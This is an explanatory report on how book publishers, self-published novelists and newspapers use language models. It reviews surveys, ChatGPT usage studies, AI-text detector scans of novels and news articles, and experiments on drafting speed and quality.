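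Hachette says it does not support using AI to communicate with authors and partners, which it counts as a "creative" use, but does support "operational" uses that help books reach more readers. The labels are a little odd, since a rejection is among the most routine things an editor writes, and writing a persuasive advertisement takes some creativity. Hachette may care more about who receives the text than about how creative it is. An agent who has spent months on a novel expects a person to have read it, and a generated letter makes her doubt that anyone did.

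Macmillan is trying to bring Google's Gemini into its work, according to The A.V. Club. Kelly Collins, a vice president, told Wired that the company's leaders had issued no directives to use Gemini "for any part of the publishing process", including to evaluate agents' submission letters. That statement does not rule out editors using Gemini on their own initiative, for example to summarize submissions, and Friedman points out that large companies don't always know what their employees are doing.

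Penguin Random House has said on the record that it uses AI detection software, which does not do any of an editor's reading. Friedman guesses that many other publishers use such software without saying so.

The accounts show more clearly that editors want to use language models for editing than that they do. One source at HarperCollins said several editors had asked whether they could paste a whole manuscript into an AI tool open to the outside, and the legal department told them not to. Some authors told Wired they suspected a model was behind revisions that did not entirely make sense. They may be right, but human editors also suggest bad revisions, so it is hard for an author to tell from the revisions alone. Friedman thinks the best test is a long back-and-forth conversation, because an editor who has not read the book closely would probably reveal that.

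Companies are also selling analysis to publishers. Publishers Weekly reports that Get Lost, a Finnish firm, has been testing BookID, which examines a manuscript to help authors and publishers position the book in the market. BookID is an example of what publishers could delegate at this stage, but it isn't evidence of how many do.

Less is known about copy-editing than about any other stage. BISG's "editorial work" may include it, but neither Bot Mutiny nor The A.V. Club mentions a case at the Big Five. Copy editors used AI less than any other profession in Bernoff's survey, so AI may well be less common in copy-editing than in marketing. However, a publisher could also buy copy-editing from an outside company whose methods it does not know.

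### Jacket copy, publicity and metadata

Publishers are most open about using language models for marketing. Sara Lloyd, the head of AI at Pan Macmillan, told Fortune (2024) that AI could be "a game changer" for selling books, and argued that it would let publishers' small marketing budgets go further. Hachette also defended this kind of use in a statement to Wired, and HarperCollins staff say the company has bought licences for Jasper, a marketing program. Evidence that publishers use models for back-cover copy still comes mainly from anonymous employees.

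An anonymous author told Wired that such marketing copy contained quotations that were not in the novel, and that the publisher "gaslit" the author when asked about it. The publisher is also unnamed, so only the author's account is available. The error is believable, because models invent quotations for ghostwriters and reporters too.

Suppose a publicist preparing an advertisement for the novel about Ruth and Daniel gives a model the synopsis and asks for a striking line from the book. The model returns a line spoken by Ruth, "You can sell a house, but never the silence in it." The synopsis contains no dialogue, so the model made the line up, and it isn't something Ruth would say. The publicist could find this out by searching the manuscript for ten seconds, but in the real case nobody did, if the author's account is accurate.

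Workload may explain why staff delegate drafts of jacket copy. One employee told Wired that layoffs had shrunk large teams to five or six people, who were handling "double or triple the number of books". That workload also leaves less time to check the drafts. BISG reports that 72% of those who use AI professionally said it had made them more efficient or productive, but this figure is self-reported and doesn't measure the quality of the copy.

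Using language models for metadata is less controversial. A model can suggest search terms such as "sibling rivalry" or "inheritance" from a book's description, and an editor can quickly remove the bad ones. The evidence for this use comes from the two surveys, so it is broader than the evidence about jacket copy but less detailed about any particular house.

### Translation, audiobooks and generated fiction

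In November 2024, the Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning, which Simon & Schuster had bought earlier that year, confirmed that it would try AI-assisted translation into English. It planned to include fewer than ten books, all commercial fiction whose English rights it had not sold and did not expect to sell. The authors had to agree, and each translation would go through one round of editing.

Those books would likely not have had an English edition otherwise, so the trial probably took little work directly from translators. But translators have reason to worry, because a publisher who is satisfied with the results could use the method for books it would once have paid somebody to translate. The quality also depends on what the editor checks in the single round of editing. An editor who compares every sentence with the Dutch is doing much of a translator's job, while one who reads only the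 English can miss a fluent mistranslation.

A publisher that orders an AI audiobook is delegating narration rather than writing, because the speech software reads out an existing text. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, now sells AI-generated audiobooks through its own reading app and shares the revenue with authors and publishers, according to Publishers Weekly.

Some companies want to publish generated fiction as well. Inkitt runs a free site for amateur novelists and sells the most successful stories through an app called Galatea. When it raised $37 million in early 2024, its plans included fiction that AI would write from a person's idea. Those plans are poor evidence of how much of the catalogue a model has since drafted, or of how much editing the drafts get. The romance writer Coral Hart has described a much more specific process, but she supplies the concepts and outlines for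 books under her own pen names.

The large houses present themselves very differently, but some of their authors want a firmer stance. In June 2025, more than 70 writers, including Dennis Lehane and Lauren Groff, published an open letter asking the houses to promise that "they will never release books that were created by machines" (Michigan Public, 2025). The houses have since cancelled or withdrawn books over suspected AI use, but those cases concern what authors submit, not what the houses do themselves.

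### Suing AI companies while using their tools

Publishers have filed about ten lawsuits against AI companies, and authors have filed at least fifteen, according to Slashdot's *Are Book Publishers Warming Up to the AI Industry?* (2026). Many of these publishers also restrict how writers may use language models. One author told Wired that publishers seem to be "feeding at both sides of the trough" when they take settlements from AI companies and then adopt AI.

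In Literary Hub's *Why Are Publishers Suing Big Tech With One Hand and Embracing AI* (2026), Maris Kreizman finds it galling that publishing executives now seem to have given in to companies that claim the right to use whole books for free, when publishers have long made authors pay for photographs or avoid quoting songs. When Macmillan turned her blog into a book, its lawyers would not let her use screenshots from television programmes without permission, and she spent about $50,000 on pictures.

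Publishers can argue that the lawsuits over training don't conflict with their own subscriptions to language models. The lawsuits are about whether a company was allowed to copy books to build its model, and a publisher can want payment for that copying and still use the model to write keywords. A publisher can also reject generated novels and still use a model to write its sales reports, because readers buy a novel for the author's work and have no particular interest in who summarised a budget.

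This defence works well for office tasks but less well for jacket copy, which helps sell an author's book and often appears to represent it. It also doesn't address the moral objection that a publisher that pays for a model it says was built from stolen books is giving money to the company it accuses.

Friedman says the online panic "bears little resemblance to what's happening at literary agencies and publishing houses". Some agencies and publishers use closed systems, which keep an author's work private and do not train a model on it. Most professionals she knows want to save time on dull tasks so they can spend more time with authors. This motive is believable because publishing pays modestly and requires long hours.

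Friedman's article came out a month before Wired's first report, which gives some support to the fears she was trying to calm. If the staff are right about rejection letters, some editors are using AI to save time on the contact with authors and agents that it was supposed to leave more time for. Friedman did warn that anyone with access to a manuscript can put it into an AI tool without telling the author, and that some service providers will be tempted to hide how much of their work a model did. She and Wired's sources disagree mostly about how often such things happen, which can't be established from a journalist's contacts or the accounts of two dozen unhappy employees.

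Publishers also have a commercial reason to say little about their use of AI. In Marketplace's *AI (still) has the publishing industry in a tizzy* (2026), Friedman says the biggest houses all admit to using AI in their business but try not to offend readers who mostly dislike it. Saying little is risky too, because an author who discovers that a blurb was generated may assume the editor's letter was too.

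Emma Dries, an agent who used to work in editorial at two of the Big Five, asked publishers to be clear "about what is being used and when." Many could not have done so in 2025, when fewer than 30% of the organisations in BISG's survey had an official AI policy and only 27% used closed or business versions of the tools. Several of Britain's largest groups have since given their staff guidance, according to The Bookseller's *Publishers outline AI practices in attempt to balance efficiency and creativity*. Some agents now add a contract clause forbidding anyone to run the manuscript through a language model.

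## What do chat records and published texts show that surveys do not?

Chat records show what people ask a language model to do, and published texts show how much of its wording reaches readers. People mostly ask a model to change text they already have, but the records seldom show whether they write for a living. Few writers say they publish generated text unedited, yet generated wording is more common in published texts than that would suggest. About a fifth of recent self-published genre novels contain a substantial amount of it, and about 9% of American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 contain at least some.

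### What people ask ChatGPT to write

In 2025 OpenAI published a study in which a model sorted messages from consumer ChatGPT accounts by topic and purpose. OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, reports that writing was the most common work task. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, two thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, criticise, translate or otherwise change text that the user supplied. On the scale of delegation, most of these requests are for criticism or rewriting. *What do people actually use ChatGPT for* reports that 10.6% of all conversations were about editing or criticising a text, 8% about producing a message or other personal writing from a prompt, and 1.4% about writing fiction.

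Users may not have written the text they supply. Someone who has Claude draft a speech and then asks ChatGPT to shorten it would count as supplying text.

The study also shows little about professional writers. According to National Review, 73% of the messages had nothing to do with work, and the rest include messages from people in other jobs, such as managers who wanted a politer email. A novelist's request for a scene and a teenager's would both count as "writing fiction". Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude, covers only conversations that match a recognised job task. In 2025 it found that users were increasingly handing over whole tasks, but that finding combines all kinds of jobs, so it can't show whether writers did the same.

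Fiction takes up far more of WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who used ChatGPT for free on a research site and agreed to have their messages published. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, used a model to classify 573,453 English conversations and found requests for fiction in 34% of them. Of the users who asked for fiction, 2% produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and fiction's share of conversations falls from 34% to 7.1% if each user is counted once. Even 7.1% is five times OpenAI's figure, partly because Gupta and colleagues also count role-play, erotica and "what if" questions. The site needed no login, which may have attracted people who wanted explicit stories.

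One WildChat user requested much the same time-travel romance in more than 30 conversations. The prompts described the characters and events in detail, and the revisions changed the heroine's school, gave the hero a murderous father and asked for some dialogue. The user supplied the plot and delegated all of the prose and dialogue. Gupta and colleagues suspect that many such people generate stories for their own reading. Because the users are anonymous, a professional drafting a novel would look the same in the data, and the records don't show how much of a reply anyone kept.

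### Scanning published text

Three studies have searched published text for generated wording, all with the AI detector Pangram. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers self-published novels sold on Amazon. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) covers previews of Amazon e-books of every kind. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers newspaper articles.

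| | Genre novels | All e-books | Newspaper articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number scanned | 14,419 | 48,193 | 186,507 |
| Published | January 2023 to March 2026 | 2020 to 2025 | June to September 2025 |
| Text scanned | Whole book | 1,000-word preview | Whole article |
| Result | 20% have more than a quarter of their text flagged | 53% of 2025 releases have some AI text in the preview | 9.1% are partly or wholly AI-generated |

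Pangram divides a text into segments and estimates how likely it is that a model wrote each one. Chakrabarty and colleagues scored each novel by the percentage of segments that Pangram labelled as anything other than human-written. A novel with 60 flagged segments out of 200 would score 30%.

In tests on 566,745 texts of known origin, the version of Pangram used on the novels wrongly flagged 0.04% of the human texts and missed 0.14% of the generated ones. Those figures come from the company's documentation, so outside tests carry more weight. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that Pangram was the only detector they tested that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy.

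Texts from before ChatGPT make another good test, because people wrote nearly all of them. Pangram flagged only 5 (0.1%) of the 5,029 older newspaper opinion pieces that Russell and colleagues gave it. It also found almost no AI text in e-books from 2020 to 2022.

The number of new books provides an independent check on the detector. Amazon listed about 1.29 million new English-language e-books in 2022 and 3.08 million in 2025. If AI caused the whole increase, it would account for 58% of the 2025 releases, and Pangram flagged 53%. The same calculation gives 27% for 2023 and 30% for 2024, compared with 23% and 34% flagged. The similar percentages are reassuring, though some of the increase must have other causes, and some flagged books would have appeared without AI.

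Detectors agree less about which texts are AI-generated than about which are human. Russell and colleagues ran a competing program, GPTZero, on 500 articles that Pangram had labeled human and 500 that it had labeled AI-generated. GPTZero labeled 10 of the first group and 108 of the second differently. Russell and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to how the two programs treat mixed texts. They may be right, but some of them work at Pangram Labs, and the comparison alone can't show which program was wrong.

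### Small errors and heavy editing

False positives matter most when AI text is rare. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of human articles, or about 10 in every 10,000. At the overall rate Russell and colleagues found, 10,000 newspaper articles would produce 910 flags, so about 1% of them would be mistakes. In the news pages of the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal, where Pangram flagged 0.71% of articles, the same 10 mistakes would be among only 71 flags, or one in seven. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human articles would be useless for those three papers, because it would produce about 100 false flags per 10,000 articles even if nobody there used AI.

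Small error rates also add up over a novel. If Pangram wrongly flagged 0.04% of segments, and a novel had 250 of them, about one in ten wholly human novels would contain at least one false flag. Chakrabarty and colleagues would then classify such a novel as having "light" AI text, a group that makes up 17% of their sample. Chance errors are very unlikely to push a human novel over the 25% threshold for substantial AI text, since more than 60 of its segments would have to be wrongly flagged. The 20% figure for substantial AI text is therefore much more reliable than the 17% figure for light AI text.

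Heavy editing leads to the opposite error, in which a detector misses AI use. A detector examines only the wording, so it can't find a plot twist that a novelist took from a model's list and wrote up herself. It may also miss a generated chapter if she has rewritten every sentence. None of these studies measured how much editing it takes to hide a generated draft. The nearest evidence comes from translation. When Russell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate 300 articles into 12 languages, the AI scores fell by 13% on average, and translation hid AI use far more often than it created a false alarm. A person reworking a draft might hide more or less AI use than translation did.

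Pangram can also flag sentences that a writer wrote herself and then had a model polish. Russell and colleagues say they cannot tell what part AI played in an article that Pangram labels as mixed. In one article that it labelled human, they found an AI-generated quotation that a source had probably sent to the reporter, who may not have delegated any writing to a model.

A flagged segment also doesn't show which subtask the writer delegated. Comparing segments of dialogue with segments of description would directly test the common view that writers delegate description and write dialogue themselves, but Chakrabarty and colleagues report only the flagged share of each book.

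### Self-published genre novels

Chakrabarty and colleagues began with all the self-published genre fiction (such as romance, fantasy and crime) released over 39 months, then excluded books that never ranked among Amazon's top 1.5 million. They drew a random sample that reflected the mix of genres and release dates, and obtained the full texts from authors, libraries and Amazon. A large publisher supplied daily sales figures. To compare old and new books fairly, they counted each book's sales from pre-orders to its ninetieth day on sale.

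| Share of the text flagged as AI | Books | Sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

A stricter definition gives lower figures but the same pattern. Books with more than half their text flagged make up 15% of the sample and earn 7.1% of the revenue. Chakrabarty and colleagues left out books that hardly sell, which probably excluded many generated ones, so the share among all books on Amazon is likely to be higher.

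The 12.1% figure is an average over a period of rapid growth. Books with substantial AI text had almost no sales in early 2023 but about 20% of the sample's sales by the second quarter of 2026. They have done less well at the top of the market, making up 10% of the best-selling 5% of the books. A few have sold very well. The most successful sold about 80,000 copies in its first year and brought in $643,000 before Amazon's share.

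The wording of the bestsellers hints at what the models contributed. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for rare expressions, meaning strings of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. These make up 41.6% of the text in the top 200 books with substantial AI text, 37.2% in the top 200 with none, and 19.1% in 200 novels that won or were nominated for literary awards. The measure can't show that a model copied any particular book. Several of the examples describe faces and bodily sensations, such as "my stomach flip-flopping like a fish out of water". *StoryScope* likewise found that models overuse physical sensations to convey emotion, which suggests that description is at least part of what models write in these novels. A few selected examples can't show whether models write more description than dialogue.

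### A few authors with many books

Delegating a draft does not always lead an author to publish more. Chakrabarty and colleagues followed 824 author names for up to a year after each name's first book with substantial AI text. In that time, 311 of them (38%) published more per month than before, and 439 (53%) released no further book with substantial AI text.

Of the 385 who released further books, 287 increased their output. Part of this result follows from how the researchers chose the group, so it is weaker evidence that AI makes authors more productive than it seems. The group excludes authors who published no further books. Some of the names also had no earlier books in the sample, so any later release counted as an increase.

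Production is uneven even among the 385 authors. The most productive quarter released 60.5% of the group's later books with substantial AI text, and the most prolific authors released dozens of books a year. The true concentration is probably greater, because the researchers counted each pen name as a separate author, so someone like Coral Hart, who has 21 pen names, would count as 21 authors. Krass mentions Bill Johns, who has 445 books on Amazon, all written by ChatGPT. He tries to produce ten a week, and some of his books have never sold a copy.

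### Are generated books taking sales from the others?

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that AI is diluting the market, meaning that the number of books is growing faster than spending on them, so each book earns less. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 case about training a model on copyrighted books, Judge Chhabria said that dilution could decide whether such training counts as fair use, but that he had seen no evidence of it.

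The most striking numbers are the weakest evidence for the argument. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the total number of books released grew 38-fold, the number selling in a quarter grew 19-fold, and quarterly revenue grew 9-fold. But the sample contains no books from before 2023, so the total would have grown 13-fold even if authors had released the same number of books every quarter. Most books also sell best when they are new, so revenue would probably have grown more slowly than the number of titles even without AI.

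The comparison of first-90-day revenue avoids this problem. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per selling book fell in six of the eight genre groups, and in seven of the eight among books with no AI text. Poorly selling AI books therefore can't be the only reason the average fell. The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where books with no AI text earned 35% more. AI text came to that group last and was least common there, as one would expect if AI caused the losses elsewhere.

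These comparisons are suggestive, but Chakrabarty and colleagues call them observational. Fantasy may have been in fashion. Revenue also rose in 2024 before it fell, even though the number of AI books grew throughout. The books without AI text in 2025 may come from different authors than those in 2023, perhaps with smaller followings. A better test would be to follow the earnings of the same human authors from year to year, in genres that AI reached early and genres it reached late.

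Kindle Unlimited could make the competition worse, because its subscribers can try an unknown book at no extra cost. In genres with a larger share of books in the programme, the sales lead of books with no AI text over those with substantial AI text is 8.5 percentage points smaller. But the sales data do not separate purchases from subscribers' reading, and genres with many Kindle Unlimited books differ from the others in many ways.

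### Previews and reader ratings

Amazon doesn't publish sales, so Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of reader ratings to estimate how much people read each book. This measure is imperfect, but in an older set of sales estimates, its correlation with sales was about 0.6 once books had been out for seven months. E-books with AI text received about 61% fewer ratings than e-books without it from the same category and month.

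Reimers and Waldfogel's AI share for 2025 is far higher than the 20% that Chakrabarty and colleagues found in novels. Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of books. Reimers and Waldfogel included every category, as well as books that nobody buys. AI text was most common in travel and computing, while romance and general fiction had some of the least. They also counted a book as containing AI text if Pangram flagged any part of its preview. A preview can mislead in either direction, because a novelist may write the first chapter herself and generate the rest, or do the reverse, as Jennifer Lepp once did.

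The two studies seem to disagree about the effect on other authors. In a later version of *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) report that authors who were already publishing before language models have increased their releases and kept their output of books without AI stable. This doesn't rule out dilution, since an author can publish as many books as before and earn less from each. They also find that the ratings of human-written books stayed roughly constant, which is harder to reconcile with dilution. Perhaps genre fiction suffered while other categories didn't, or perhaps authors sold as many copies at lower prices.

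Readers may gain a little from the extra choice. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated in May that AI books raised the value readers got from books released in 2025, beyond what they paid, by about 7%. That is a small gain given that the number of books more than doubled, and in the later version of their paper they describe it only as modest.

### Newspapers

Russell and colleagues collected articles from the websites of 1,528 American newspapers. Pangram, an AI-text detector, labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and 4.0% as mixed. The share was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. By subject, it ranged from 27.7% for weather reports to about 5% for crime and 4% for war.

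That pattern broadly fits what editors say about delegating short, routine stories. Advance Publications, which owns Cleveland.com, used AI for 81% of its weather reports and says so openly. But some owners use AI much more widely. At Boone Newsmedia, Pangram flagged two thirds of science and technology articles and more than half of lifestyle and leisure articles for AI use.

At the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal, 4.6% of opinion pieces contained AI text, compared with 0.7% of news articles. Most of the opinion writers whose pieces contained it were occasional contributors such as politicians, executives and scientists, whom a survey of journalists would miss. The papers' regular columnists used almost no AI text.

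Articles in languages other than English had a much higher share, at 31%, and most of them were in Spanish. Local papers may be using AI to translate their stories. Russell and colleagues doubt that translation alone explains the figure, because translating a text usually lowered its AI score in their experiment. However, they tested only one translation model.

All of these data come from one summer more than a year ago, and the share has probably risen since. Russell and colleagues looked at ten reporters, picked because Pangram had flagged several of their articles. The flagged share of their articles rose from zero before ChatGPT to 16% in 2023, 36% in 2024 and 40% in 2025, and reached 90% for one reporter. These reporters aren't typical, but the lack of flags on their older articles is useful evidence that the detector isn't just reacting to their style.

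### Why so few writers report what detectors find

In Bernoff's survey, about 5% of fiction authors said they published generated text without significant editing, while 20% of the novels contain a substantial amount of generated text. Both figures can be right because the survey figure is a share of authors rather than novels, and it leaves out authors who said they edited the generated text significantly.

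Suppose 90 authors write their own books and release one each, while 10 authors use generated drafts and release five each. Those 10 are 10% of the authors, but they account for 50 of the 140 books, or 36%. A survey of authors would therefore find 10% and a scan of books would find 36%, even if everyone told the truth.

Editing can widen the gap. If seven of the ten rework their drafts but keep more than a quarter of the generated wording, they can truthfully say that they edit significantly. Only three authors in the hundred would then report publishing generated text without much editing, but the scan would still flag 36% of the books. Very heavy editing would narrow the gap, because if two of the seven changed almost every sentence, the scan would classify their ten books as human-written and the share would fall to 29%.

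In the newspaper sample, 9% of articles contained AI text, but only 1,453 of the 34,608 writers (4%) had any article that Pangram flagged.

The surveys and scans also cover different people. Bernoff surveyed working writers, whereas anyone can publish on Amazon. In the eight narrow categories where Reimers and Waldfogel followed individual authors, AI text appeared in more than 40% of the books by authors who had started publishing since 2023, but in about 10% of those by established authors. A survey that mostly reaches established writers will therefore find less AI use than a scan of all new books.

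Some writers surely hide their use of AI, but the surveys and scans could both be right even if none did. Up to 28% of Bernoff's fiction authors had a model draft text for them to edit, which could account for 20% of the novels if much of the wording survived. Journalists also admitted to more drafting, at about 21% in his survey and 10% in the British one, than Pangram found in American newspapers. The surveys and scans seem inconsistent only if one assumes that the few writers who publish drafts unedited are the only ones whose published work contains a model's wording.

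Writers are reluctant to tell readers that they use AI. None of the novels disclosed whether they contained AI text, and when Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles from different newspapers, they found that seven disclosed it. But writers who don't tell readers may still admit to using AI in an anonymous survey. To measure under-reporting, researchers would have to ask the people whose texts they had scanned. Russell and colleagues tried this on a small scale by emailing those of the ten reporters who had a public address, but none replied.

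## Does delegating the drafting make writers faster or their work better?

Delegating a first draft saves a lot of time on short business documents. In experiments with fiction, the savings are smaller or harder to trust. Weaker writers usually gain more in quality than good ones, and people who use the same models write more similar texts. Nearly all of these experiments used texts of 1,000 words or fewer, and most used models that are now obsolete.

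### Two early experiments

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by Noy and Zhang, reports the best-known measurement of speed. In early 2023, they gave 453 professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, two realistic tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each, such as writing a press release or a delicate email. After the first task, half of the participants signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second. The others signed up for an unrelated program. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

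The group with ChatGPT took 40% less time on the second task, or about 16 minutes instead of 27, and its grades were 18% higher. People who had done badly on the first task improved most, while those who had done well kept their grades and finished about ten minutes sooner.

Most users delegated nearly everything. A third of them said they submitted ChatGPT's first answer unchanged. Another 53% said they edited it, but on average they worked for only 3.3 minutes after pasting in the text. The editing did not help, since ChatGPT's raw output scored as well as the versions they handed in.

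Noy and Zhang acknowledge that the tasks suited a chatbot because they called for generic, persuasive prose and required neither factual accuracy nor knowledge of a particular company. A ghostwriter who has to check every quotation against a recording would lose some of those 11 minutes.

Doshi and Hauser (2024) studied AI help with ideas rather than drafting in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, some could request up to five, and the rest got none. A separate group of 600 people rated the stories.

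Access to five AI-generated ideas raised ratings of stories' novelty by 8.1% and of their usefulness (roughly, how publishable they seemed) by 9%. The gains went mainly to writers who had done poorly on a test of verbal creativity, whose stories were rated up to 26.6% better written. The most creative writers gained almost nothing. Stories by people with access to AI ideas also resembled one another more than stories written without them, and several later experiments have found the same.

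### Measured and remembered savings

Hosanagar and Ahn (2024), in *Designing Human and Generative AI Collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI and, on a later day, another with ChatGPT. The students reported that the second story took 36.2% less time overall, with drafting taking 68.6% less time and editing taking longer. These figures are weaker evidence than Noy and Zhang's because they come from an exit survey and everyone had practised on the first story. Noy and Zhang had a comparison group and saved a copy of each text every minute.

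A newer experiment with timed sessions found a much smaller time saving. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) asked 200 people to write a story of 250 to 350 words and gave half GPT-5 mini. Those with the model took 18.6 minutes on average, about 10% less than the 20.6 minutes the others took, even though 91% of them had the model write at least one complete draft. Jo and Raghavan suggest that reading, judging and revising the model's text used up much of the time it saved. They also offered bonuses for good or original work, which gave people a reason to keep working. The 20-minute limit, with a short extension for stories of the wrong length, may have narrowed the difference by hurrying slower writers.

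Drafting is also only one part of most writing jobs. Suppose a ghostwritten article takes 25 hours, including 10 for drafting. If a model cuts drafting time by 68.6%, the job takes about 18 hours. If the draft then needs three extra hours of editing, the total rises to about 21 hours, a saving of about 15%.

Fiction authors who use AI told Bernoff that they were 57% more productive on average. None of these experiments followed a novelist while writing a whole book, so they can't confirm or refute that figure.

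### Literary prose, prompted and fine-tuned

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers, nearly all from American creative-writing programmes, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang or Margaret Atwood. Writers and models received the same instructions: 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of what should happen.

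In a second comparison, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples, which changes the model itself, whereas a prompt only gives it something to read before it answers. The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They bought an author's e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words.
2. GPT-4o wrote a plain description of what happens in each passage.
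3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on these pairs, so that it learned to turn a description into the author's wording.
4. They gave the trained model the summary for the contest. They had left the original of that passage out of the training.

If an author had written the scene between Ruth and Daniel, one pair might be the description "A woman tells her brother, in the first person, that she has sold their father's house" and the 400 words in which she tells him.

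The 28 writers then compared human and generated excerpts without knowing which was which, and never judged their own. So did 516 college-educated general readers. The table shows how often each group chose the generated excerpt. (The figures for prompted models follow from the odds ratios in the paper.)

| Question | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted model | 27% | 57% |
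| Closer to the author's style, prompted model | 29% | 51% |
| Better written, fine-tuned model | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned model | 74% | 80% |

The odds ratios make the preference look larger than the percentages do. A ratio of 8.16, for example, means the trained writers chose the fine-tuned model's style 74% of the time.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon analyse the same contest with 131 lay judges, so their paper is not independent confirmation. They report that experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of pairs when the models were only prompted, whereas the table implies 73%. Their figure is higher because they decide each pair by a majority of three experts, which makes any preference look stronger.

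Their paper also gives the judges' reasons. Lay judges tended to reward excerpts that flowed well and were easy to follow. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. Experts looked more at point of view, imagery and what a character's behaviour revealed, and they quoted specific lines more often. The experts agreed with each other moderately well, while the lay judges hardly agreed at all. A copywriter whose readers want clarity may therefore lose little by using a prompted model's draft, but a literary novelist who used one could lose the readers she cares about most.

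Fine-tuning seems to work mainly by removing the habits that trained readers dislike, such as clichés. It also removes the patterns that detectors rely on. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the excerpts from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models, so scans of published novels would probably miss most text from a model fine-tuned on an author's books.

Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, compared with the $25,000 the human writers would have charged for a manuscript of that length. But Chakrabarty and colleagues leave out the cost of the person who would have to steer the model and edit its raw text.

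The contest also put the human writers at somewhat of a disadvantage, because they were paid $75 an excerpt to imitate somebody else's voice. The models might have done worse against writers working in their own styles. The fine-tuned results come from only 30 generated excerpts, one per author, each compared with three human ones.

### From 450 words to a novel

A 450-word excerpt is less than half a per cent of a 100,000-word novel. It can show whether a model handles sentences and voice well, but not whether the model can prepare an ending or keep a minor character interesting for 300 pages. The instructions also told both sides what should happen, so the contest tested what Flower and Hayes call translating, but not planning. It is good evidence about delegating the wording of a scene after writing a detailed outline, but poor evidence about delegating a whole novel.

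Chakrabarty and colleagues chose short excerpts partly because models could not yet sustain a long narrative without help. Newer systems can keep a story consistent over 100,000 words, but readers want more than consistency from a novel.

Some of the best evidence on how readers judge longer texts comes from translation. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), 15 avid readers compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word excerpts from Japanese, Polish and French books. When they read each version straight through, as they would a published book, they preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could easily be chance. When they compared the versions passage by passage, they preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 cases, or 68%. Small weaknesses apparently bother readers less when they are following a story. But the original author had already supplied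 the plot, characters and order of events, so the result is weak evidence of how readers would judge a story whose model had to invent them.

The same experiment casts doubt on automatic judging, because every automatic method, including asking a language model, favoured the AI translations. Rankings of current models on long stories often depend on such methods. In *POLARIS* (2026), for example, GPT-5.4 ranks first among the models tested on story writing, but it also did much of the scoring. The ranking may be right, but human readers would have to confirm it.

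A reader who prefers a passage in a blind test may still not buy the book. Self-published novels with substantial AI text account for a smaller share of earnings than of titles, although this may be partly because their authors spend less on editing and advertising.

### Ideas, drafts or revision?

Hosanagar and Ahn assigned their students to three groups that used ChatGPT differently. The first let it do everything and only accepted or rejected the results. The second came up with the idea and outline, then had ChatGPT draft and edit the story. The third worked with ChatGPT at every stage.

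Readers rated the first group's stories about a third of a point lower, on a seven-point scale, than those of the other two groups, which did equally well. For these students, delegating the wording did not lower the quality of the stories as long as they had done the planning themselves, but delegating the plan as well did, especially for the better writers. The time savings did not differ significantly among the three groups, so those who delegated the planning gained little by it. One of them felt "super removed from the content of the story".

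The amount of text the model supplies at once also matters. *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) had 131 people, mostly regular writers, each write three argumentative essays of at least 250 words: one alone, one with GPT-3 suggesting the next sentence, and one with GPT-3 suggesting the next paragraph.

| Compared with writing alone | Sentence suggestions | Paragraph suggestions |
|---|---|---|
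| Quality (1 to 7) | 0.29 lower | 0.18 higher |
| Words per unit of time | No significant change | About a fifth more |
| Satisfaction (1 to 20) | 2.14 lower | 1.89 lower |
| Ownership (1 to 20) | 3.66 lower | 5.65 lower |

Single sentences may have interrupted the writers' thinking without giving them anything to build on. Paragraphs helped with speed and slightly with quality, but they cost people the most ownership. Professional writers showed no significant gain in quality, though only about seven of the participants were professionals, too few to settle anything. (Noy and Zhang's participants enjoyed their tasks more with ChatGPT, perhaps because few people feel strongly about owning a press release.)

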